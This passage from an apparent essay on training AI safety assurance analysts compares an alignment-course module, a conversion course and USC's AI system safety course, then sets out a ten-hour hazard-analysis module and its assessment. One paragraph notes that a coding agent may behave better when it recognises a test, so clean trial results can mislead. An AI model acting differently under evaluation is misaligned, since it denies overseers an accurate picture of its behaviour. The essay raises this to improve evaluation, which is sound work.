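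Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, discuss what belongs to a research field, and a topic can be part of a field without belonging in a 30-hour introduction to it.

### Three remedies

One remedy is a module inside an existing alignment course. Another is a conversion course for people who have finished alignment training and want to work in assurance. Organisations could also recruit safety engineers and teach them about AI.

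The University of Southern California already offers training for such engineers. Its *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)* course lasted four and a half days in March 2026 and cost $3,300. The course carries 3.2 continuing education units, which normally means 32 hours of teaching, so the price is about $100 an hour. Participants need prior knowledge of system safety and software safety. The course surveys machine learning, agents and autonomous vehicles, then covers hazard analysis, the testing of language models and an organisation's own AI policy.

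One of the course's aims is to establish "why AI is just another tool in a suite of software functionalities". That attitude encourages engineers to use methods they already trust, but it could mislead them about the coding agent, which, unlike an ordinary tool, may behave better when it recognises a test. The outline lists reinforcement learning and agents, but not deception or test recognition, so an engineer who relied on this course alone might accept the 300 clean trials too readily.

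Recruiting these engineers could be harder than training them. Employers seem to struggle to assess people from other fields, according to interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and with seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. Three organisations had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates did not know what evidence of ability employers wanted. One candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven candidates could no longer justify putting more into the move.

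Employers have reasons to be careful. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that some people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. The interviewees came from fields ranging from law and government to healthcare and technology, so their experience may not match that of safety engineers. Most of the candidates came forward after an earlier article on hiring in the field, which may have attracted people who were having trouble. Still, a certificate from USC would not help an engineer much if the person reading her application did not know what system safety was, and a work trial in hazard analysis would give her a better chance.

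There is little direct experience of conversion courses. The training programme ML4Good has created a non-technical governance version for people who do not plan to become researchers, but governance training can consist mostly of public policy, as BlueDot Impact's does. A conversion course for assurance would need to include supervised work in an organisation that uses AI.

One of the professionals interviewed in 2026 suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment, which tested whether they could analyse a problem, write, make recommendations and communicate. Those who passed could spend two paid years at a federal agency. A similar scheme for assurance could place alignment graduates with hospitals, auditors and standards bodies, if someone there had the time and knowledge to supervise them.

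| Remedy | Time | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module in an alignment course | About ten hours | Other material dropped from the course, and markers' pay | Students in Stuttgart produced basic analyses after a one-hour lecture and two hours' training in each method |
| Conversion course | Perhaps 40 to 80 hours, then months of supervised work | About $4,000 to $8,000 at USC's hourly price, plus a trainee's salary | Apparently untested for alignment graduates, but supervised practice is normal in safety-critical work |
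| Teaching safety engineers about AI | Four and a half days at USC | $3,300, plus time away from work | The course exists, but its effect on the quality of engineers' analyses is apparently untested |

If the hospital needs an analysis this year, it should look for a safety engineer and have an alignment researcher question her conclusions about the agent. Neither would need to retrain completely. A conversion course makes more sense for a country that expects to need hundreds of AI auditors, because the cost of organising placements is hard to justify for a handful of people. The module is by far the cheapest of the three, and an alignment course could try it without waiting for employers or governments. It will produce beginners, so the organisers should make it optional and spend an hour or two teaching everyone else what they need to know to work with a specialist.

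### A ten-hour module

The module could use the hospital's appointment software for the lessons and save a different system for the assessment.

| Hours | What students do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Correct a list that confuses hazards with their causes |
| 2 | Draw the control structure, question someone who plays a booking clerk, and draw it again |
| 2 | Find unsafe control actions and write two loss scenarios, without using AI |
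| 1 | Ask a language model what they missed, and give a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion |
| 1 | Write one claim for a safety case, list the evidence for it, and look for a defeater |
| 1 | Compare a test result with a limit fixed in advance, and record the decision for someone who wasn't there |
| 2 | Complete the assessed task |

Students work without AI first because of the results from Broccia and colleagues and because, according to Siddique, reading a draft narrows what people look for. Both reasons are tentative, but this order takes no extra effort. If the model then finds a scenario that the class missed, the teacher can ask why, and students get some practice judging when a model is useful.

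For the assessment, students might analyse an AI agent that sorts repair requests for a housing association. They get a three-page description, the agent's test results and ten minutes with someone who plays the night dispatcher. If they ask what happens to a request that the agent marks as routine at two in the morning, the dispatcher says nobody reads it until nine. A tenant who reported a smell of gas could therefore wait seven hours for a reply, and students could not learn this from the agent's accuracy score.

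Each student hands in a hazard, a control structure, three unsafe control actions, one loss scenario and a constraint that someone could check. They also write half a page advising the housing association whether to release the agent, limit what it does or keep it switched off, and they name the person who would have to make that decision.

Two people, at least one of them a practising safety engineer, mark each answer. Siddique notes that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system, so the markers can't expect a single correct analysis. They can check that the hazard is a state of the system, that the scenario uses something the dispatcher told the student, and that the constraint would have prevented the delay. If each marker spends 20 minutes on an answer, marking a class of 30 takes 20 hours and, at $100 an hour, costs about $67 a student. A free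 course would have to raise that money from its funders.

Students who fail should get written comments and a second attempt on a different system, since they will probably learn more from the criticism than from the lectures. Those who pass can show employers the marked analysis, which is better evidence of ability than a certificate of attendance. But that analysis is a beginner's work on a small, well-described system, so an experienced analyst should still check the first analysis they do for an employer.
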